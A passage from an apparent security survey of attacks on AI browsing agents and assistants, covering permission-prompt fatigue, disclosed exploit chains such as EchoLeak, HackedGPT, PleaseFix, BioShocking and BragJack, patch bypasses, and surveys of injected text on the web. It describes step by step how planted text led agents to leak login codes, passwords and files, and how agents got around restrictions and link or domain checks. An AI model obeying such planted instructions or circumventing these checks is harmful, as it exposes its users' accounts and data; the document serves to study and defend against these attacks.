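Chrome, CELLMATE, SOPGuard and INTACT all leave some decisions to the user, and there is good evidence that people approve repeated prompts without reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic also reports stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might refuse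 such commands more often, but they would have to do so far more often for prompts to count as a strong defence.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why this happens. Of 290 user reports about agents that work with files, 105 described cases where user review failed. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

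If people refused SOPGuard's pop-ups as rarely as the testers refused dangerous commands, about 86% of the leaks it caught would still go ahead. That figure is probably too high, because most people can judge a warning that data from their pharmacy is about to go to Reddit more easily than they can judge a line of code. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

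This favours defences that ask the user rarely, and about something the user understands. CELLMATE asks once, before the task starts, which is more like approving a plan. INTACT would have interrupted 112 of the 1,091 harmless tasks in Iqbal's test. In 58 of those, the step concerned a cookie or consent dialog, which many people already dismiss without reading. Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text the model receives, but concedes that few would read a long document and that the result could be "security theater".

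The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines injections that make browsing agents click through a website's own approval page, granting access that the user's task didn't require. It proposes a check on the website's server that doesn't depend on the agent's model or on a person's attention.

### The flight time

The table shows how each defence would handle the request to copy the departure time, assuming the email is genuine and the calendar is on a different origin from the mail. Even two products from one company usually count as different origins. Gmail and Google Calendar, for instance, have different host names.

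| Defence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and detectors | Allow | The email contains no planted text, though a detector may raise a false alarm |
| Agent Origin Sets | Allow | The gating function should find both sites relevant |
| CELLMATE | Ask before the task | The user confirms permission to read mail and add a calendar entry |
| Extended same-origin rule | Block | After reading the mail, the agent can't send a request to the calendar |
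| SOPGuard | Ask at the calendar | The text carries the mail site's label |
| INTACT | Block, in effect | The planner can't carry text from one element to another |

CELLMATE would reject the request as worded, because "my email" and "my calendar" don't name any sites. INTACT doesn't forbid the transfer, but its planner chooses the text for the calendar without access to the email. The user would therefore have to include the departure time in the request, which is only slightly quicker than typing it into the calendar.

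SOPGuard handles the task most sensibly of the stricter defences, though the user has to click once. But its pop-up identifies the transfer by the two origins, which would be the same if the agent were about to copy something else from the mailbox. A user who has just asked the agent to copy data from mail to calendar will expect the warning and is likely to approve the transfer.

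## Published attacks on products in use

CELLMATE, SOPGuard and INTACT are research prototypes, so most people who use browsing agents today don't have them. Security researchers regularly attack the products these people use, usually with test accounts. When an attack works, they normally report it to the vendor privately, allow time for a fix and then publish a demonstration. Unlike the Trail of Bits report, most of these publications name the product and give dates, so readers can see what failed and how the vendor responded.

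In some of these attacks, every tool worked as intended, but the agent followed the attacker's instructions. In others, the attacker also had to get past several software checks.

### Attacks through the agent's ordinary tools

On 20 August 2025, Brave published an attack on Comet that required only a Reddit account. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who opens a Reddit page and clicks Comet's button for a summary. A comment on the page contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it, but Comet's agent reads them anyway. Without further action from the user, the agent looks up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, gets Perplexity to email a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's Gmail and posts the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account.

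Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request, so the model treated the comment as part of the task. Comet also didn't restrict the agent to the page it was summarising. The agent opened the other sites with the user's logins, as it would for any task that needed them. The same-origin policy had no effect because no script was reading across origins. The agent then posted a public comment without asking the user.

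Only the first of these failures looks much like a bug, and the rest are normal functions of a browsing agent. The chain did use one small quirk, an unusual spelling of Perplexity's address that counted as a different site, so the user's existing login didn't block a request for a new code. Perplexity would probably not have fixed this quirk if someone had reported it alone. The login code was also a sensible protection by itself, as long as only the user could read the user's mail.

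Brave reported the attack on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The attack appeared to have stopped working by 13 August, so Brave published its findings. Later tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, 21 October) describes two other ways for planted text to enter the context. One starts when a user takes a screenshot of a page in Comet and asks about it. Comet could still read text too faint for a person to notice, and passed it to the model along with the user's question. A filter that checked only the text of the page would miss it.

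Fellou, another agentic browser, somewhat resisted instructions in hidden text but followed those in visible text. It also sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, so just asking to see a site exposed the agent to whatever the site's owner had written. Brave had reported the problems to Fellou in August and to Perplexity on 1 October, and its timelines list no fix from either company. Brave's post describes the later steps only in general terms, as malicious use of the browser's tools, so it is good evidence of how an exploit chain can start in these two products but weaker evidence of what it can lead to.

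On 3 March 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix. Two of them targeted Comet, and both began with a calendar invitation from the attacker. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click" because the user never clicks on anything suspicious, but the user must still ask the agent to handle the invitation.

In one attack, the agent opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, while giving the user the answer they expected. In an ordinary browser, the sandbox prevents scripts in a web page from reading files on the disk unless the user explicitly permits it. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, Zenity's Stav Cohen traced the problem to the agent deciding whether to allow access based on its own interpretation of what the user wants.

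The other attack reached 1Password, a password manager that Perplexity had integrated into Comet in September 2025. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that, in the set-up it tested, 1Password's extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website. These settings are convenient and fairly safe while only the user operates the browser, but Comet's agent could also open the vault, display a stored password and send it out by opening a web address that contained it.

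In a longer version of the attack, the agent changed the password of the 1Password account itself and collected the secret key that 1Password requires to sign in on a new device. This gave the attacker access to the whole vault. A second login factor would have prevented this takeover, although the agent could still have leaked individual passwords from the unlocked vault.

Zenity Labs writes that the attack requires no software vulnerability, and Zenity's technology chief said of PleaseFix, "This is not a bug." The same press release calls the findings critical vulnerabilities. 1Password investigated for about three weeks and concluded that its product had no vulnerability. All three descriptions are defensible, since each company's software worked as intended, but they leave it unclear who should fix the problem.

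Both vendors changed their products. In January 2026, 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask the user before filling in a password. In February, Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask more often before sensitive actions, and let users block the agent from sites they choose. Zenity Labs considers the block the strongest of Perplexity's measures, because it works whatever text the model has read. However, users have to set up the block and 1Password's options themselves, and Zenity Labs writes that they are at risk by default.

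Zenity later extended PleaseFix to five browsers and demonstrated the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit found that Claude's extension has a tool that runs new scripts in a page. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes an attack that uses this tool. The attack began with one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox. It copied the user's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. It also worked in the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

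In one attack on Atlas, the agent filled the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but a restriction stopped it from checking out. It then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. A restriction on Atlas can't cover what other agents will do at its request, and a tester who examined either agent alone might have found nothing wrong.

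LayerX's BioShocking attack, published in June 2026, gets around the model's judgement more directly. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a page the attacker owns. The page leads the agent to act as if it were playing a game in which the usual rules don't apply. As one of its moves, the agent opens the user's signed-in GitHub account, copies login credentials and gives them to the attacker. The attack combines a failure of the model's safety training with the agent's normal abilities to open signed-in sites and carry text from one site to another.

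LayerX tested Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's extension, and all six leaked the credentials. The credentials were in a plaintext file in a controlled test environment. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) describes the data as "saved passwords, session cookies, or private tokens", which is more than LayerX demonstrated. LayerX doesn't give version numbers or say how many attempts each product needed.

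LayerX reported the attack to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, roughly five to eight months before publication. OpenAI fixed Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX found that the patch failed. According to Mascellino, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three vendors never replied. LayerX argues that asking the user before the agent copies data from a signed-in account would break the chain. That would work only if the user refused, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many users would approve.

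### Attacks that get past several checks

EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest public example of small failures combining into an exploit chain. Copilot is an office assistant, not a browsing agent, but it also combines access to private data with exposure to text from strangers. The attacker only had to send the user an email.

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the chain in *EchoLeak* (2025). Several things had to happen in order:

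1. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let the email through.
2. Copilot put the email in the model's context together with the user's private material. This is normal, since Copilot answers questions by looking up relevant messages and documents.
3. The model followed the planted text and put private data into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them.
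5. The address belonged to an image, so the user's software loaded it without waiting for a click. Software that displays images does this all the time.
6. A content security policy, which is a list of the domains a page may load material from, should have blocked the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so Microsoft's own service delivered the data.

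The faults in steps 1, 4 and 6 are failed checks, and each looks minor on its own. The missed link format would have left an odd link in an answer. The overly broad list of domains was harmless until someone put private data into an address. Microsoft had followed good practice by layering the checks, so that one failure shouldn't be enough for an attack to succeed, but EchoLeak got past every layer.

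The third step is harder to classify because no line of code is wrong at that point. Aim Labs, the research team that found the attack, calls it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from an outsider causes the model to use data the outsider has no right to. Willison (2025), commenting on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, recognised the attack as a variant of ones he had already seen in a dozen products, and as another case of his "lethal trifecta".

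Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft assigned a single CVE with a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. However, Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Aim Labs had disclosed several chains involving the vulnerability.

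Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven weaknesses in the ChatGPT chatbot with its web tool. Three let an attacker deliver an injection through a comment on a page the user wants summarised, a site that ChatGPT finds in a web search, or a link that opens ChatGPT with a prompt already submitted. The other four remove barriers that would otherwise have kept the injection harmless.

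One barrier was the separation between two models. Tenable's tests suggested that ChatGPT doesn't read web pages itself. It uses a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, and that model has no access to the user's memories or earlier messages. An attacker could therefore use planted text to take control of SearchGPT and still be unable to steal that data from it. This sensible design resembles the safeguard that Lee and colleagues tested, which kept page text away from the part of the agent that makes plans.

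Keeping SearchGPT away from the user's data failed as a protection because its answers go back into the conversation with ChatGPT, which does have access to that data. Planted text could make SearchGPT include new instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. A display bug could hide these instructions from the user. OpenAI also had a check that removed unsafe links from answers, but it always accepted addresses belonging to Microsoft's search engine Bing, including those that forward the visitor to another site. An injection could also get ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory, so that it would leak data again in later conversations.

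The display bug and the gap in the link check are ordinary software faults that OpenAI can correct. Reading the conversation, saving memories and submitting prompts automatically from links are features, although one could argue that OpenAI should never have built the links that way. Tenable's researcher Moshe Bernstein told SecurityBrief UK that the flaws "seem small" individually but together form a complete chain.

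In one of Tenable's demonstrations, the attacker left a comment on a blog post and the user asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. When the user sent a follow-up message, ChatGPT displayed images whose addresses carried private information to the attacker's server. Tenable showed this on GPT-5, the current model at the time. It demonstrated the memory attack on the older GPT-4o, so the evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to that attack is weaker.

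OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of the weaknesses, but several of the demonstrations still worked on GPT-5 when Tenable published them. In 2026, Yang and colleagues also got ChatGPT to send data from its memory to an outside server. They used the same injection and access to memory as Tenable's attacks, but got past the remaining barriers in a different way.

### Commands from another extension

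In BragJack, the agent's orders come from a malicious browser extension instead of planted text. The user must first install the extension. It needed only two common permissions: one to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change the browser's network traffic.

Forever Security, the company that found the attack, says the five products it tested share a design. A component in the browser takes screenshots, opens files or clicks, depending on the product. It accepts commands only from one trusted web page run by the vendor, such as Gemini's site for Chrome. An extension isn't supposed to command this component, but it is allowed to change web pages, including the trusted one. The extension could insert code there and issue commands that appeared to come from the vendor.

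The flaw was that the products relied on a page that other extensions could alter with a normal permission. Like the forged requests that Lee and colleagues sent to open-source agents, the command doesn't arrive as page text, so the model's defences against prompt injection don't apply.

The results varied by product. The table is based on the findings that The Hacker News reported on 16 September 2026.

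| Product | What the extension could do | CVE and score | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read files and browsing history, take screenshots | None | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None | $600 |

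The Chrome case is the best documented. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirms that it reported the vulnerability to Google and that Google released a fix in early January 2026. Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome come from Forever Security's own account, though vendors don't usually pay for reports they think are wrong.

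Findings that gave control of the agent earned between $600 and $5,000. The Comet finding received no CVE, although Forever Security considered it the worst of the five. Payouts and CVEs are evidently unreliable indicators of what an attacker could do with these flaws.

In another attack of this kind, called ClaudeBleed, LayerX showed that any other Chrome extension could send commands to Claude's extension. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* attributes this to a combination of two weaknesses. The extension accepted commands too freely, and it trusted them based on the site they came from, without checking which program was running there. CyberScoop reports that LayerX used the flaw to share files from Google Drive, send emails as the user and take private source code from GitHub.

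On 6 May 2026, Anthropic released a patch that added permission prompts before sensitive actions in its browser extension. According to AI Central's *open sesame*, LayerX bypassed the patch within three hours by switching the extension to a mode that doesn't ask for permission. The prompts and the option to turn them off were both reasonable features, but the patch failed because an attacker could use that option in the user's place.

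*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a related finding that Manifold Security published that July. Claude's extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. If the report is right, that setting was an important part of two separate exploit chains within three months.

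### How well the fixes held

Perplexity's first fix for the Reddit attack was incomplete, and Anthropic's patches for BioShocking and ClaudeBleed worked only briefly. After the first PleaseFix attack, Perplexity blocked the agent from accessing any local files. Zenity Labs got around the block twice, each time by writing the file's address in a form that the block didn't detect.

The block on local files in the last example was a sound rule, but the code that recognised which addresses it covered was faulty. The failure is discouraging because defenders usually recommend fixed rules like this over a model's judgement, though programmers can correct the code. Browser makers have spent decades finding every way to write the same address, and developers of agentic browsers have to repeat some of that work.

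Fixes for the Reddit attack and BioShocking, by contrast, try to make a model recognise a malicious request, and the attacker can always write a new one. A successful patch may stop the published version of the attack but leave most variants working. It still helps, because an attacker who wants to copy the published version now has to do some work.

Published accounts are also biased toward patches that failed, because a researcher who gets past a patch has a new result to announce, while one who fails usually publishes nothing. These accounts include no bypass of Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak or Google's fix for the Chrome flaw, and there may be other fixes that worked but were never written about. The record is good evidence that patches often fail against the people who found the original attack, who know the product unusually well, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all patches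 fail.

### How much a demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that flaws could be combined into a working attack in one version of a product, with particular settings. Before Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, one could have doubted that an injection would get as far as running scripts on other sites, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit had found only the preconditions.

A demonstration gives almost no information about how often an attack works. A researcher whose attack succeeds 5% of the time needs only about 20 tries on average to record a success on video. Leak rates in SOPBench varied widely even within one browser, and the published attacks on Comet could work rarely or almost every time. The six leaks from six products in LayerX's test also do not mean that a user of those products would lose data in every such attack.

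The companies that found these attacks also have commercial interests. Brave competes with Comet and was building its own agent when it published the Reddit attack. Zenity sells security for AI agents. Noa (2026), in *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft*, presents LayerX, since acquired by Akamai, as an "All-in-One AI & Browser Security Platform". In its account of the Chrome flaw, Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks' own browser as protection against such attacks. These companies gain when customers are worried, which helps explain the attacks' dramatic names.

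Their interests are a reason to doubt how they describe the attacks more than the findings themselves. A company that fabricated an attack would risk its reputation, since the vendor could easily test the claim. Vendors also confirmed many of the findings. Microsoft and Google assigned or accepted CVEs and released fixes, Perplexity acknowledged the PleaseFix attacks, and 1Password published a security advisory. The evidence for BioShocking is weaker. OpenAI fixed it and Anthropic tried to, which suggests that both took it seriously, but LayerX's own account is the only evidence for the other four products.

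Researchers' interests probably have a larger effect on which attacks they look for. They choose popular products and dramatic harms, such as emptying a password vault. They have less reason to publish an attack that slightly biases a shopping recommendation, although it might be easier and more profitable. Products with no published attacks may have attracted less attention.

Some of these results may also be out of date, because Atlas no longer exists, and Comet, Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT have all had newer models since most of the tests. Anthropic's recent results suggest that the injection step in a chain now works much less reliably against its models. However, model improvements had not ended successful demonstrations by August and September 2026, the dates of Zenity's attacks on five browsers and of BragJack.

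### The links that recur

The table compares the chains link by link. "Planted text" means the model followed instructions from an outsider. A failed check is a software protection that should have stopped the attack but didn't.

| Case | Planted text | Private access used | Way out | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | Yes | Gmail, Perplexity account | Public reply | Spelling of an address |
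| Comet screenshots; Fellou | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | None described |
| PleaseFix on Comet (March 2026) | Yes | Local files, password vault | Opening an address | None |
| BioShocking | Yes | GitHub account | Move in a game | None |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Mail and documents | Loading an image | Injection filter, link removal, list of domains |
| HackedGPT | Yes | Memories, chat history | Loading an image | Separation of models, link check, display |
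| BragJack | No | Varies by product | Varies by product | Protection of the trusted page |

The seven rows aren't a random sample, because researchers with similar interests chose them, so the counts mean little, but the pattern is still informative. In every case where the researchers describe the whole chain, the attacker uses access that the user or the vendor had already given the assistant. The data then usually leaves through a routine browser action, such as opening an address or loading an image, so simply blocking that action would also break ordinary browsing.

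Failed checks are less common. Fixing every software fault in the last column would have blocked EchoLeak at several points, but the March PleaseFix attacks and BioShocking would still have worked. Stopping those requires a model that reliably ignores planted text, or an agent with less access. Even a model that ignored all planted text would not have stopped BragJack, because the agent carried out commands from the vendor's own page.

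## What has been observed outside the laboratory

The attackers in these demonstrations were researchers. An attack on a real user would have four stages: someone plants text for an AI on a page, an agent reads it, the agent obeys it, and a complete exploit chain harms the user. There is plenty of evidence for the first stage and very little for the last.

### Planted text

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most thorough count of prompt injections on web pages. It covers 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches, partly by hand. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or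 about one page in 124,000.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They retrieved only results that matched their search phrases, so this part of the data can't show how common injections are.

Very few of the injections, 13 in all, sought confidential information. Nine of those asked for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the other four asked for secrets such as API keys. About 58% of the injections tried to disrupt the AI, for example by making it produce random numbers. About 27% tried to stop AI from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, 20% tried to expose bots, such as automated job applicants, and 10% promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. These percentages add up to more than 100 because some injections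 had several purposes.

About half of these injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that an agent working from a screenshot or the accessibility tree doesn't see. Site operators themselves had planted 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and other contributions from visitors, the route Brave used in its Reddit attack on Comet.

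The true number of injections is certainly higher, because searching for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and an attacker can show planted text to AI agents while hiding it from crawlers. Several of the most damaging demonstrations began with an email or a calendar invitation, which a survey of public web pages cannot find.

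### Why the surveys disagree

Two companies published their own surveys at about the same time. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also used Common Crawl, while a March 2026 report from Unit 42 used telemetry, the data Palo Alto Networks collects through its own systems.

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1.2 billion addresses from one archive, plus targeted searches | Several archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | Company telemetry |
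| What counts | A known phrase that works as an instruction to an AI | A known phrase, with Gemini and then people judging its intent | Detected injections, graded by the harm intended |
| Total | 15,387 injections | Not published | Not published; 12 cases described |
| Most common aim | Disruption (58%) | Not ranked | Irrelevant output (28.6%) |
| Data theft | 13 injections | "A small number" | One case described |

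Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection as a weapon, while Google found mostly simple experiments and pranks. Much of this disagreement comes from how Unit 42 rates severity. It uses the attacker's intent, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. An injection that tells an AI to delete a database is therefore "critical", even if the agents that read it have no access to a database. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's findings. Google found similar attempts and judged the one it describes unlikely to succeed.

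Unit 42's report and the study by Khodayari and colleagues both include the same joke, an instruction for the model to repeat the name of a vegetable millions of times. Khodayari and colleagues count it as an offensive attempt to disrupt a system, whereas Unit 42 gives it low severity. Unit 42 opens its article by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. This helpful request might itself count as an injection under the rule Khodayari and colleagues used.

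The surveys also differ on how often the text is hidden. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of injections were in visible text, but Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 1.5% of theirs as visible. One reason is that half of their injections were in headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list among its delivery methods. Khodayari and colleagues also counted off-screen text as hidden, whereas Unit 42's examples of visible text include page footers, which users normally have to scroll to see.

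Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. Much of the planted text is also old. Of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

The most worrying examples for users of browsing agents are attempts to get money. Unit 42's 12 cases include several, one of them an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten selected cases, including attempts at financial fraud and API key theft. These examples are good evidence that someone wants agents to steal, but they don't show that any agent has done so.

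### Agents that read and obeyed

None of the surveys measured how often browsing agents read planted text. Some of the people who planted it may know, because 598 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are traps for bots, which ask an AI to contact a particular address or reveal itself in some other way. A visit to that address would suggest that an AI had read and obeyed the text. The site owners' logs would be excellent evidence, but the researchers studied only the planted text.

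In a test of whether models obey injected instructions, 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing 100 selected injections, each worded differently. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of runs. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, obeyed in five of their 800 runs.

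Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received its code. The rates differed because plain text conceals where an instruction came from, while the code often reveals that the text is hidden from human readers. Some of the apparent resistance was due to errors, which ended about 13% of all runs, often because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and obeyed it anyway.

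The 1.6% rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 15,387 injections work, because the researchers sampled distinct wordings, whereas 54 templates account for 95% of the injections on the web. Most of the injected instructions that models followed in this test were also harmless. For example, a model failed if it followed an instruction on the page to summarise it in German.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used fake documentation for a programming library to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them.

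Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, four of which paid for the fake key. In the DeBank test, two other models judged the fake site legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison. The payment result isn't directly comparable with the 1.6%, because Zscaler counted models and Khodayari and colleagues counted runs. But it is unsurprising that more models failed here, since the agent had payment tools and buying a licence key is a plausible part of a programming task.

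### Looking for a victim

Cryptocurrency payments are public, so anyone could check the attacker's wallet in the first campaign Zscaler described. SC Media reports that the wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. This suggests that no agent had paid the requested price into that wallet by the time of the check. The payments it did receive may have come from people, since the site also tried to cheat human developers.

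Unit 42 found a more elaborate attempt in December 2025. A page with a scam ad for "military" glasses contained 24 prompt injections meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad review system in use.

Iqbal writes that these attacks are "already manifesting in practice" and mentions agents that leaked login codes. That example comes from a demonstration by Brave on Comet, and the demonstration had no real victim. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case in which text planted on a web page caused a browsing agent to harm its user.

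In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance through a confirmed exploit chain that included an AI tool. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, traces the theft to June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then, the attackers had learned about his colleagues, and in September they used a fake job interview to infect another engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they emptied the wallets.

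The first infection probably looked like a minor incident that Binance had handled well. The case shows how small failures add up, but Constantin mentions neither planted text nor a browsing agent, so it isn't evidence that attackers have used the chains described in earlier sections.

### Why harm could go unseen

A lack of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for most kinds of crime. A browsing agent sends money or shares files through the user's own login, often from the user's own computer, so the website's log records an ordinary action by the account's owner. The user may not notice a $3 payment, or may blame it on a forgotten subscription, a stolen password or a mistake by the agent.

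To find the real cause, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read just before it acted. A list of visited pages isn't enough, because pages change. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the 4,608 injections in their data that had been in the body of a page, and could not find 1,583 (34%). Some of those pages may have changed, and others may have shown different content to an automated browser. Either way, a user who discovered a theft months later might find nothing suspicious on the page that caused it.

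In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a Korean news column on the Binance theft, Lee Kwang-wook (2026) advises companies to record what an AI has read, which functions it has used and who approved its important actions. He also advises limiting how long they keep this information, because the records can contain personal data and trade secrets. A full record of a browsing agent's activity would help explain a theft, but it would also include the user's emails and bank pages, which attackers would want to steal.

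Occasional small thefts through browsing agents could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large wave of serious ones is unlikely. If agents were emptying password vaults in large numbers, victims would complain even if they didn't know the cause. The companies that run the models also receive the text their agents read, so they are better placed than anyone else to search for attacks, as far as their retention and privacy rules allow.

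### Does AI make chaining easier?

Chaining has traditionally required an expert who can keep many small weaknesses in mind and see how they fit together. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens describes a case from his work as a security tester in which he found three bugs in an afternoon, rated medium, low and informational, and combined them to obtain credentials for a company's cloud systems. He argues that AI agents can now do this work cheaply, and says the chains they find in his own tests still surprise him.

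This is a practitioner's testimony, published on the blog of HackerOne, which sells help with sorting bug reports. He supports it with HackerOne's figures for 2025, including a 540% rise in reports of prompt injection and a 233% rise in reports of AI systems with excessive permissions. Those figures count reports of individual flaws, and they would rise if more companies released AI products or more people looked for bugs in them, even if nobody had used AI to build a chain.

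Laboratory measurements give the claim some support. Both MUZZLE and the agent swarms described earlier found working injections automatically, and some of MUZZLE's attacks took several steps. These results show that AI can do much of the trial and error, but experts built both systems, so the results don't show that a beginner could do the same. MUZZLE also searched for text to plant that would steer an agent through its normal tools, a different task from combining software bugs like those in EchoLeak.

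Lee Kwang-wook cites a case that Google disclosed in September 2026, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large credential theft in under six hours. That is impressively fast, but the intruder may already have been highly skilled. In the Binance theft, the attackers' own use of AI seems to have mattered less. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who considers Binance's internal AI tool the only new element and says the other steps needed no AI.

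This is fairly good evidence that AI saves attackers time, and weaker evidence that it replaces their skill. Lack of skill may not be the main obstacle anyway. Researchers published working techniques for stealing data through agents in 2025, and copying them would have taken little expertise, yet Google found no significant use of them on the public web months later. Google's explanation is that AI systems used to be too unreliable at carrying out malicious actions to be worth attackers' effort. It expects this to change soon, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers are automating their own work. If Google is right, browsing agents will become worth attacking as they become useful enough for people to trust them with a bank account.

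## How CVSS scores a chain

Most companies decide how urgently to fix a flaw by looking at its score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rather than working out every way an attacker could use the flaw. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS and designed it to rate one vulnerability at a time, so it is awkward to use for flaws that matter only together.

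To score a vulnerability, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions about it, called metrics. The base metrics describe the flaw itself and should not change over time or from one user to another. Version 3.1 has eight of them.

| Base metric | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From how far away can the attacker strike? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low, High |
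| Privileges required (PR) | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None, Low, High |
| User interaction (UI) | Does anyone else have to take part? | None, Required |
| Scope (S) | Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary? | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much private data can the attacker read? | None, Low, High |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | None, Low, High |
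| Availability (A) | How badly can the attacker disrupt the service? | None, Low, High |

A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical. Analysts publish their answers beside the score in a short code called a vector. For example, AV:N means the attack vector is Network.

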